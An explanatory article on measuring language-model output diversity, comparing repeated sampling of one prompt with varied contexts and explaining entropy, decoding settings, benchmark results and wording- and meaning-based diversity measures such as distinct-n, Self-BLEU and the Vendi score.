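# Measuring the output diversity of language models: one prompt sampled many times versus varied contexts

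## What a language model's output diversity is

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It answers a request by drawing one continuation at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. The model's output diversity is how much these answers vary. It matters because people use these models for tasks such as fiction and brainstorming, which suffer from a narrow range of answers, and for factual questions, where a wide range is a sign of error.

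*Fixed-prompt sampling* means sending a model the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation with nothing else changed. For example, sending "Write a metaphor about time" fifty times shows which metaphors that prompt yields and how often. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 25 models in *Artificial Hivemind* and found one dominant answer, that time is a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated it with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found a river in 80.5% of the 750 answers.

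*Varied-context sampling* puts the same request at the end of many different texts, for example fifty that include a conversation about gardening, a set of instructions to write like a poet, and a string of legal questions. It shows which changes in the preceding text make one kind of answer more likely and another less likely. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) gives some examples from Anthropic's model Claude. Given the plain request, Claude answered "Time is a river." With additional structured material in the context, it compared time to clay in the hands of an invisible potter and to a dumbwaiter in a mansion. These examples show that such a shift can happen, but they are too few to show how often it does.

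Neither procedure can replace the other. A model might answer the bare request with a river metaphor 45 times out of 50 and still produce dozens of other metaphors when the earlier conversation changes. Another model might give ten metaphors in response to the bare request and the same ten, in the same proportions, after any conversation. Sampling one answer from each of fifty contexts isn't enough either, because two answers may differ due to their contexts or due to random sampling. With several samples from each context, an entropy decomposition can divide the total variation between these two sources.

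### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks the next one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ in a context $x$ is therefore a product of token probabilities, which Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write in this form:

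$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The context $x$ is everything that precedes the answer. It includes the request, any earlier turns of the conversation, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation) and the chat template (the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next). The model also conditions each token on the answer's earlier tokens. If it samples "river" after "Time is a", for example, the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

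*Decoding settings* are the rules that turn token probabilities into text. *Temperature*, written $\tau$, raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens more weight. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4%, while "sunlight" rises to 8.1% and "water" rises from 0.1% to 3.4%.

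*Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The original definition, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero. *Min-p* sampling instead keeps each token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in the rainbow example at temperature 3 is 3.44%; "water" falls just below it, and only "light" and "sunlight" are kept. Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p to make text more diverse without losing coherence, a benefit that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute.

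Output diversity also depends on the model's training. A *base model* has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the usual stages as supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers, then preference training on ranked answers, then reinforcement learning that rewards correct outputs.

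Post-trained models tend to have fewer plausible continuations at each step than base models. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of the open-weight Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that post-training typically cut the effective number of next tokens by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, the drop could be as large as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. These figures count tokens, not ideas, so a model that can word a river metaphor in many ways may still produce no other metaphor. Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers although many would be valid.

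### Output classes, entropy and the effective number

Two answers can differ in nearly every word and still make the same comparison. Anyone who wants to count answers therefore needs a rule for when two texts are the same, and an *output class* is a group of texts that the rule treats as one answer. For metaphors about time, a natural rule goes by the thing to which the text compares time. (Some studies do without classes and score the similarity of pairs of outputs instead.) The probability of a class $c$ is the sum over all the texts in it:

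$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses this sum to calculate the probability of a meaning from the probabilities of individual sentences. Nobody can list every wording of a river metaphor, but the share of river metaphors in a sample estimates the probability that the model will produce one.

Entropy summarizes how evenly the probability spreads over the classes:

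$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when all outputs fall in one class, and for a given number of classes it is highest when all are equally likely. Few people have a feel for units of entropy, so researchers often report its exponential, $e^{H}$, called the *effective number*, which is the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. A fair six-sided die has an effective number of six, and a loaded one has a lower effective number.

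Take an invented sample of fifty answers that fall into four classes.

| Class | Answers | Share $p$ | $-\ln p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 40 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| thief | 4 | 0.08 | 2.526 | 0.202 |
| weaver | 3 | 0.06 | 2.813 | 0.169 |
| candle | 3 | 0.06 | 2.813 | 0.169 |

The last column adds up to an entropy of about 0.718, so the effective number of classes is $e^{0.718}$, or about 2.05. By this measure, the sample is about as diverse as one with two equally common classes, although it contains four. If the four were equally common, the effective number would be exactly 4.

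Samples with different distributions can have almost the same effective number. A sample of 25 rivers and 25 thieves has an effective number of 2, close to that of the sample in the table, but the first is evenly split while the second has one common answer and some rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point about their own results, so they report the share of the largest class alongside the effective number.

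Their data also show how much measured diversity depends on what the investigator counts. Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors. When the researchers counted all 1,229 comparisons, the effective number was 6.23. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, it was 1.86. Both figures pool answers from fifteen models, so they measure the diversity of the group, not of any single model.

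A *repertoire* is the set of output classes whose probability exceeds a stated threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the repertoire in the table has four classes; with 7%, it has only the river and the thief. A threshold is necessary because, without truncation by top-p or a similar rule, a model can produce any string of tokens, so a list of what it can write would include every string. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that the softmax function, which produces the token probabilities, never gives any token a probability of zero.

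### Why a repertoire belongs to a context

Decoding settings alone can change a repertoire. A higher temperature may raise a rare class's probability above the threshold, and truncation may remove the class. Changing the context can have a much larger effect, even when the request and the model's weights stay the same.

Fortier and colleagues drew 100 metaphors per topic and condition from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. When the context was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the continuations were varied, with comparisons ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, as an assistant might begin its reply, 87% of the metaphors used a river. Other topics were not all as concentrated. With the same opening, the most common comparison for language, a bridge, reached only 21%. It is hard to say which of the two sets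 of time metaphors is the model's repertoire, because each is the repertoire for its own context.

The chat template, which most users never see, can have a similar effect. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) generated 1,024 news headlines from a single instruction asking for random news, once as plain text and once inside the full template. The headlines covered sports, health, politics and other subjects when the instruction was plain text, but were overwhelmingly about science when it was inside the template.

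Commercial chat services also add their own text to the context. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the Claude apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, which the company occasionally revises. It publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, but only some chats use that version. Anthropic has also given the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. A person who types the same words into the app on Monday and Tuesday may therefore be sampling from two slightly different contexts. The revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other programs call the model, so samples from the app and the API may also differ.

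A "fixed" prompt is therefore fixed only if the investigator holds all of this constant. Nobody can measure a model's diversity without a context, because even an empty prompt is one. The weights determine the entire mapping from contexts to distributions, and any experiment samples only a small part of it. So calling a narrow repertoire "intrinsic" to a model can only mean that it stays much the same across a stated range of contexts, and the claim is stronger when the range is wider. The range might be twenty paraphrases of the request, each with and without a system prompt, under stated decoding settings.

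### When diversity is wanted

Whether variation is good or bad depends on the purpose of the request. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts the research literature by that purpose. Variation is good in creative writing, in brainstorming, and where outputs should represent the range of human groups and cultures. It is bad in factual answers, where it amounts to error, and in safety, where a model should keep to its constraints however the user phrases the request.

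One request can call for both consistency and variety. Dhingra's example is a question about managing severe chronic pain. The medical facts and dosage warnings should be the same every time, but the answer should offer a variety of treatments. Whether outputs count as different also depends on the level at which they are compared. Two programs can have different code but the same correct result, and that difference is harmless, which is another reason to define the output classes before counting.

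A single output can't show how diverse a model's outputs are. A user who sees one river metaphor can't tell whether the model produces only river metaphors or has four equally likely metaphors. Comparing one output from before a prompt change with one from after it is hardly more informative. If the shares in the table above were the true probabilities, two outputs from the same context would fall into different classes about 35% of the time, so a user could easily mistake random variation for the effect of a prompt edit.

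For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers with experience judging model outputs on open-ended tasks. Participants said that single outputs gave them a misleading picture. They wanted to know how much outputs vary for the same input, and whether the differences they see after changing a prompt are meaningful or just noise. These questions correspond closely to those behind fixed-prompt and varied-context sampling. Before she had API access, one participant recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviors. Several others used models to generate synthetic data, for which overly uniform outputs were a serious problem. Those who built systems for end users worried that outputs would vary too much, though they wanted stable content rather than identical wording.

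The participants had no shared way of measuring any of this. Many drew five to ten outputs and judged them by impression. One described stories that had different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether these counted as similar. Ten of the thirteen participants were PhD students, and the researchers recruited through referrals, so the interviews illustrate how some specialists work but don't show how common these habits are.

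People's impressions of diversity also depend on how the outputs are displayed. In a later experiment, Reif and colleagues showed people two sets of answers to one prompt, generated at slightly different temperatures, and asked which set was more diverse. Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with a graph that merged shared wording than with a plain list, though the list was better for finding specific differences between the outputs of two prompts. The scoring treated the higher-temperature set as more diverse, which is questionable for some requests. In one example from the same work, a model asked to name a Greek god or goddess answered Zeus at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing varied.

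## Sampling one prompt many times

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) treats fixed-prompt sampling as a Monte Carlo method, which estimates probabilities from repeated random draws. The estimate for each class is its share of the sampled responses, so the value of the result depends mostly on how the investigator collected them.

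### Collecting the samples

Measuring diversity this way requires prompts with many valid answers, because a model that answers "Paris" fifty times when asked for the capital of France isn't showing a lack of diversity. For *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark described below, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such prompts of four types: random choices (rolling an imaginary 20-sided die), loosely specified facts (naming a capital city in Africa), creative writing, and matters of opinion. They took another 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to select requests that were clear, called for ordinary prose and allowed several distinct answers. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels on 85 of 100 test prompts, so some of the 1,000 probably have only one good answer.

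Measured diversity also depends on who writes the prompts. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each question 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. The questions they wrote themselves produced more stable answers than questions from existing datasets. Prompts that researchers write for a study may therefore make a model look more repetitive than it is in ordinary use.

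Next, the investigator keeps the context fixed and records all of it, including the system prompt, any earlier turns, the available tools, the exact model version and the date. Web search is a particular problem because each search can give the model different text, so two calls with the same prompt may not share a context. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues switched off search and other tools where they could. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues left search on because they wanted to measure what users see. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the variation they found comes from the search results, the model or how the provider routes requests.

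Temperature 1 without truncation is the natural reference point because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other setting, the measured diversity reflects both the model and the decoding rule. For models that produce hidden reasoning before answering, researchers should record the reasoning level and output limit along with the decoding settings. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the limit for Claude Opus 5 was 24,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, so a long chain of reasoning could leave no room for an answer.

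Each draw needs a fresh session, because asking for "another one" in the same conversation adds the earlier answers to the context. If the software accepts a random seed, each draw also needs a different seed. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) changed the seed for each of its 30 draws per prompt. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that outsiders cannot verify that draws from a closed model are statistically independent.

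Some samplers deliberately make draws dependent. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) builds on a method called arithmetic sampling. It arranges all possible outputs around a circle, gives each an arc proportional to its probability, and picks the outputs at evenly spaced points from a random start. Every output keeps its original probability, but a batch contains fewer repeats. With three draws per question, the method covered about two to four percentage points more of the common human answers than independent draws did. The model was the same in both cases, so a count from this kind of sampler isn't comparable with one from independent draws.

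The number of runs needed depends on what the investigator wants to know. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested how many runs it takes to identify the item a system most often lists first. When that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

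Refusals belong in the results because the model writes them with some probability, like any other answer. Network errors are not samples from the model. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues kept 168 refusals and 592 requests for clarification, and excluded 653 failures of their collection system. If 20 of 50 responses are river metaphors and 10 are refusals, dropping the refusals raises the share of river metaphors from 40% to 50%.

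This can distort comparisons between models, because failure rates differ. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of 1,490 requests and GLM 5.2 gave badly formatted answers to 12.1%. Claude Opus 5 had no failures of either kind. Badly formatted answers are also outputs, so they should be counted in a separate category.

Researchers should report results for each prompt before averaging them. In the data of Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, differences between individual prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variance in stability, while topic, country and the choice of system together accounted for less than 5%. An average can hide such differences. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had a model answer survey questions in the role of various people, with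 50 calls for each of 100 combinations of person and question. For 57 of the combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times, so the mean entropy of 0.145 came entirely from the other 43.

### Caching, provider defaults and temperature zero

Response caching can make a model look perfectly repetitive. If software between the investigator and the model stores finished responses, it may return the first answer to every later identical request, so fifty calls yield one sample and 49 copies of it. Long answers that match character for character are a warning sign. *Prompt caching*, which many providers offer to cut costs, doesn't cause this problem, because it stores the model's intermediate calculations for the prompt and the model still samples a new answer each time.

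Provider defaults are harder to detect. An investigator who doesn't set a temperature gets the provider's settings, which may include a truncation rule that removes rare answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most APIs defaulted to a temperature below 1 or to top-p sampling. A provider can also change its default, which may change the measured diversity even when the prompt and model stay the same.

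Several recent models don't let users set the temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k (a rule that keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens), according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting, as *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) requested temperature 0 from four models, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned errors. Its software then retried without the setting and recorded the change, which is good practice. Samples collected this way use the provider's decoding settings, so if they differ from those of an open model sampled at temperature 1, the cause may be the decoding as well as the model.

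A provider may accept a temperature setting without applying it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested temperature 1 for 105 models but warns that providers don't apply the request uniformly. Parikh therefore treats the variety of each model's answers as a rough indicator of the temperature actually used. That is reasonable, but it means the variety can't also be a clean measure of the model's diversity at temperature 1.

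At temperature zero, the decoder picks the most probable token at every step, which should give the same text every time. Repeated samples therefore don't show how often the model would give other answers at a higher temperature. For example, a model might produce a river metaphor in all 50 samples at temperature zero, whether it would do so in 80% or 30% of samples at temperature 1.

Temperature zero is still useful for checking whether an unusual answer is a model's default or came up by chance. When Parikh repeated the census at temperature zero, most of the models that had given unusual answers gave answers closer to those of other models, so much of their originality had come from random sampling.

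Repeated calls at temperature zero can still return different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and a server may change that order depending on which other requests it is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may change too. How often each answer appears therefore depends on near-ties and server load, so these frequencies don't estimate the model's probabilities.

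Variation at temperature zero can come from differences in context as well as from rounding. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports differences between runs at that setting, which for the model Phi-4 were larger than at some higher temperatures. The runs were conversations among several models, and the researchers attribute the differences to how each run started and developed.

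### What plain resampling has found

NoveltyBench is the best-known benchmark of this type. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues had each of 20 models answer all 1,100 prompts ten times at temperature 1. A trained classifier grouped answers that a user would find redundant, and the researchers counted the groups. They also calculated a *utility* score for a user who has an 80% chance of asking for another answer after each one. Each new answer adds its rated quality to this score, with less weight for later answers, and repeated answers add nothing. Selected results show how far the two scores can diverge.

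| Model | Distinct answers in 10 draws | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Small models gave the most varied answers, but more variety didn't always mean higher utility. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o but had a lower utility score, while Gemma 2 2B did well on both measures. Variety also didn't always fall as model size increased, since the 405-billion-parameter Llama model gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion-parameter one.

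All of these models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) tested ways to increase diversity in newer models, using NoveltyBench prompts. The baseline was plain resampling, with 20 draws for each of 100 prompts.

| Model | Distinct answers in 20 draws, temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.87 | 19.28 |
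| GPT-5-mini | 15.25 | not tested |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14.48 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.96 | 7.38 (with top-p 0.9) |

It is tempting to compare GPT-5-mini's 15.25 with GPT-4o's 2.88 and conclude that the problem has largely gone away. But the two experiments differ in the number of draws and in the prompts. More draws uncover more classes even if the model stays the same. For classes with probabilities $p_c$, the expected number of distinct classes in $k$ independent draws is

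$$E[\text{distinct}_k] = \sum_c \left(1 - (1 - p_c)^k\right)$$

For the invented metaphor table in the previous section, with shares of 80%, 8%, 6% and 6%, this gives 2.49 classes in ten draws and 3.23 in twenty. Dividing by the number of draws doesn't make the results comparable, because the same model would then score 0.25 with ten draws and 0.16 with twenty.

The number of draws can't explain the whole gap, though. Twenty draws are two batches of ten, so on average they contain at most twice as many distinct answers as ten draws. If the classifier sorts consistently, GPT-5-mini would have averaged at least 7.6 distinct answers in ten draws on the same prompts, which is more than any of the 20 models averaged in 2025. The rest of the gap could come from the new models or from the choice of 100 prompts, and only rerunning the old models on those prompts could show which.

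Even 15 "distinct" answers may not differ very much. Zhang, Xin and Zhong had another model compare the same GPT-5-mini outputs in pairs, and it rated their difference at only 2.88 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The number of distinct answers also varies widely between prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation across prompts was 7.44, compared with about 5.8 if the prompts were spread evenly between 1 and 20 distinct answers. The prompts must therefore cluster toward the two ends, with some almost always producing a new answer and others almost always repeating one.

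Comparable scores for newer models are hard to find. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compiles creativity scores from many benchmarks. It lists NoveltyBench results for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro, but none for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other experiments cover recent models but use different tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) is mainly about training models with automatically checkable rewards, but it also tests GPT-5.6 Sol on problems with several correct solutions. The researchers drew eight responses to each of 1,920 prompts and found an average of 1.71 different correct solutions per prompt at the easiest level and 1.18 at the hardest. In one set of graph problems, all 1,024 responses were correct, but 95.1% of pairs used the same solution, compared with about 19% if the model had chosen evenly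 among the possible ones. These figures count only verified solutions, and are weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol would write metaphors or stories.

Parikh's census collects one-word answers in 96 categories, such as trees or cheeses, from models as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answers eight times per category. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 1.6 different answers per category, and it named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times. Both answers are unusual among the models in the census, so a model can differ from others and still repeat itself.

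In AlienBench, models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 describe an alien creature, and judges count how many of ten features differ from those of Earth animals. This main score doesn't measure how much a model's descriptions differ from each other, so thirty near-identical descriptions of a rolling crystal could score as well as descriptions of thirty different creatures.

*Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the river metaphors, measured repetition by the similarity between responses rather than by counting classes. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. They converted the responses into numerical vectors and averaged the similarity of all pairs within each set of 50. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of sets. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection typically scored between 0.1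 and 0.2, but part of the gap arises because answers to the same query share a topic, while random pairs mostly don't.

Jiang and colleagues overstate how aggressive their sampling is when they call it maximally aggressive, because top-p 0.9 can discard up to a tenth of the probability at every step. If a single token determined the metaphor in the invented table, top-p 0.9 would keep the river, the thief and one of the two 6% metaphors. The other 6% metaphor would never appear in any number of samples.

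### What decoding settings can change

Temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their order, so at a given step the river remains more likely than the thief at any temperature. In the same invented example, raising the temperature to 1.5 would lower the river's share from 80% to 64% and raise the effective number from about 2.05 to 2.87. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the higher temperature would also make top-p 0.9 keep all four metaphors. Because the settings interact, an experiment that changes two at once can't separate their effects.

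The Qwen3-4B result in the table above doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because Zhang, Xin and Zhong also set top-p to 0.9 in the condition they label "high temperature". In that condition, the number of distinct answers fell from 10.96 to 7.38, while the wording of the outputs became slightly more varied. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they raised only the temperature, and the number of distinct answers rose from 17.87 to 19.28, close to the maximum of 20. On fiction prompts, though, the same change lowered DeepSeek's judged diversity from 5.31 to 4.74, so raising the temperature alone doesn't have a consistent effect.

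Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p sampling has a similar problem, because three settings changed between the two runs and the result doesn't isolate the effect of min-p. With min-p at 0.1, temperature 2 and no top-p truncation, 61.2% of similarities were above 0.8, compared with 79% in the earlier run. The responses therefore remained considerably repetitive under one configuration meant to increase diversity. (They describe the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, but their chart shows averages per query, so the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.)

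*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports another comparison in which two sampling settings changed at once. A base model's diversity, measured by embedding similarity, was 11% lower at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 than at temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. The lower temperature should reduce diversity and the higher top-p should increase it, so the 11% difference may be the net result of two opposing effects.

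Testing every combination of settings in a grid avoids the problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.2 to 1 with each of four top-p values on several versions of the open model OLMo. Top-p had no consistent effect on how similar the stories were. Temperature clearly affected only the supervised fine-tuned version, whose self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose.

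Sampling at temperatures above 1 has made content modestly more diverse. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23. At temperature 2, the text was often too garbled to categorize. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 with Llama 3.1 8B and found slightly more variety in names, style and tone, but almost none in genre.

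Some experiments found larger effects. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the similarity of GPT-4o's ideas at three temperatures. Similarity was 0.382 at temperature 0 and barely different at 0.5, but fell by 0.061 at temperature 1. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 15 samples at each of six temperatures from 0.2 to 2 and found that higher temperatures increased diversity. The temperature range affects such results, because an experiment that starts near zero includes settings at which a model has little chance to vary. The evidence suggests that between temperature 1 and the point where text breaks down, decoding changes wording more reliably than ideas, with large differences between models.

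### From frequencies to claims about a model

Sampling one prompt many times supports claims such as "With this context and these settings, about 80% of the model's answers compare time to a river." If 40 of 50 independently drawn answers made that comparison, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 67% to 89%. Another researcher can check the claim by repeating the draws if the provider still serves the same model.

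The same 50 answers can't show that the model is unable to produce a metaphor missing from them. The metaphor may appear in another context, or it may be rare in this one. Sato points out that no number of independent draws guarantees that a possible output will appear.

If a model never gives an answer when a prompt is repeated, that also doesn't show it can't give that answer. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set out to measure what models "cannot" generate, but one of their own experiments shows why resampling can't measure this. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro for a different answer each time while keeping the earlier answers in the conversation. All three then produced roughly as many distinct answers as a group of eight people. The models were able to give those answers but rarely did so in response to the plain request.

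The frequencies don't identify a cause either. A river share of 80% could result from the pretraining data, post-training, the chat template, a hidden system prompt or a provider's truncation rule, and the 50 answers would look the same in each case. Comparing a large model with a small one from the same family doesn't isolate the cause, because the two may also differ in their training.

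## Deciding which outputs count as different

Every count in the previous section depends on a rule for when two outputs are the same. "Time is a river" and "The years flow past us like water" share no words but make the same comparison. "Time is a thief" makes a different comparison, though it shares three of its four words with "Time is a river". The first pair is therefore more diverse by a measure of wording, and the second is more diverse by a measure of meaning.

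### Measures of wording

The simplest measures count *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. *Distinct-n* divides the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs by the total number:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

For single words, the two river sentences score 11/11, or 1, the highest possible score, because none of their eleven words repeats. The sentences about the river and the thief score 5/8, or about 0.63. The pair with one idea therefore scores much higher than the pair with two.

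*Self-BLEU* has the same weakness. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how much of one text's wording also appears in another. Self-BLEU averages it over all pairs in a set of $k$ outputs, so a high value means low diversity:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)$$

Both measures detect stock phrases and templates well, but they miss ideas repeated in different words. In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took 90 mathematics problems, each with two different worked solutions. They replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other's steps until both followed the same reasoning. Distinct-1 should have fallen, but it rose by 0.5% on average.

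Distinct-n also depends on the length and number of outputs. If a model answered only "River" and "Thief", the pair would score 1 instead of 0.63, although the comparisons are the same. Fifty sentences of the form "Time is a ...", each with a new noun, contain 200 words, 53 of them different. They score 0.27, far below the two-sentence set, although they contain 25 times as many comparisons. Distinct-n scores are therefore comparable only between sets with the same number of outputs and similar output lengths.

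*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares measures of how varied the wording is in English texts and recommends reporting three: Self-BLEU, the repetition of long n-grams, and the compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text because such text compresses more. The three correlate weakly with each other, so each adds information, but only about wording.

### Measures of meaning

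An *embedding model* converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Averaging over all pairs gives the *mean pairwise distance*:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

This measure can detect paraphrases that distinct-n misses. However, it depends on topic as well as the answer itself, so two different metaphors about time may score as similar. Text shared by every answer, such as a closing offer to write another version, may also raise the similarity of all pairs.

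A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their content, and another embedding model could give the same texts a different value. *Artificial Hivemind* reports a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, but Jiang and colleagues write that this range only shows the scale and is not a matched baseline for answers to the same prompt.

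A matched baseline needs two reference values from the same prompt and embedding model, the average similarity among paraphrases of one answer and the average similarity among answers that people agree are different. Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and paraphrases average 0.9. If clearly different metaphors average 0.5, a score of 0.8 for the model's outputs indicates a lot of repetition, but if they average 0.78, the same score indicates very little.

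*Natural-language-inference* scores look for contradictions. A trained model labels each pair of texts according to whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) turns the labels into a diversity score:

$$D_{\text{NLI}} = \sum_{i \neq j} c(y_i, y_j), \qquad c = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{neutral} \\ -1 & \text{entailment} \end{cases}$$

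Checking whether two outputs contradict each other works for replies that make claims, since "You missed everything" contradicts "You missed nothing". It works less well for fiction, because two stories about different people can both be true, so the pair would be labeled neutral however much the plots differ.

### Why pairs and classes give different answers

If ten outputs fall into two classes of five, 25 of their 45 pairs contain two different answers. If they instead form one class of seven and three answers that each appear once, 24 of the 45 pairs differ. The pairwise difference is almost the same, but the second set has twice as many classes. Pairwise averages give rare answers little weight because an answer that appears once is in only nine of the 45 pairs.

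The share of differing pairs becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a large sample spread evenly over $m$ unrelated classes, this share is about $1 - 1/m$, so doubling the number of classes from 10 to 20 only raises it from 0.90 to 0.95.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this ceiling. The investigator puts the similarities of all pairs into a $k \times k$ table, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by $k$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix show how its total similarity divides among independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can be treated like class probabilities, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

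$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The similarity function must be *positive semidefinite*, which guarantees that no eigenvalue is negative. For two outputs with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The Vendi score is 2 when the outputs are unrelated, 1.38 when their similarity is 0.8, and 1 when they are identical. If similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the score equals the effective number of classes.

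*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family with an adjustable order $q$:

$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Lower values of $q$ give more weight to rare answers and higher values give more weight to common ones, so the ranking of the two sets of ten depends on $q$.

| Measure | Two classes of five | One class of seven, three single answers |
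|---|---|---|
| Share of differing pairs | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Number of classes (order 0) | 2 | 4 |
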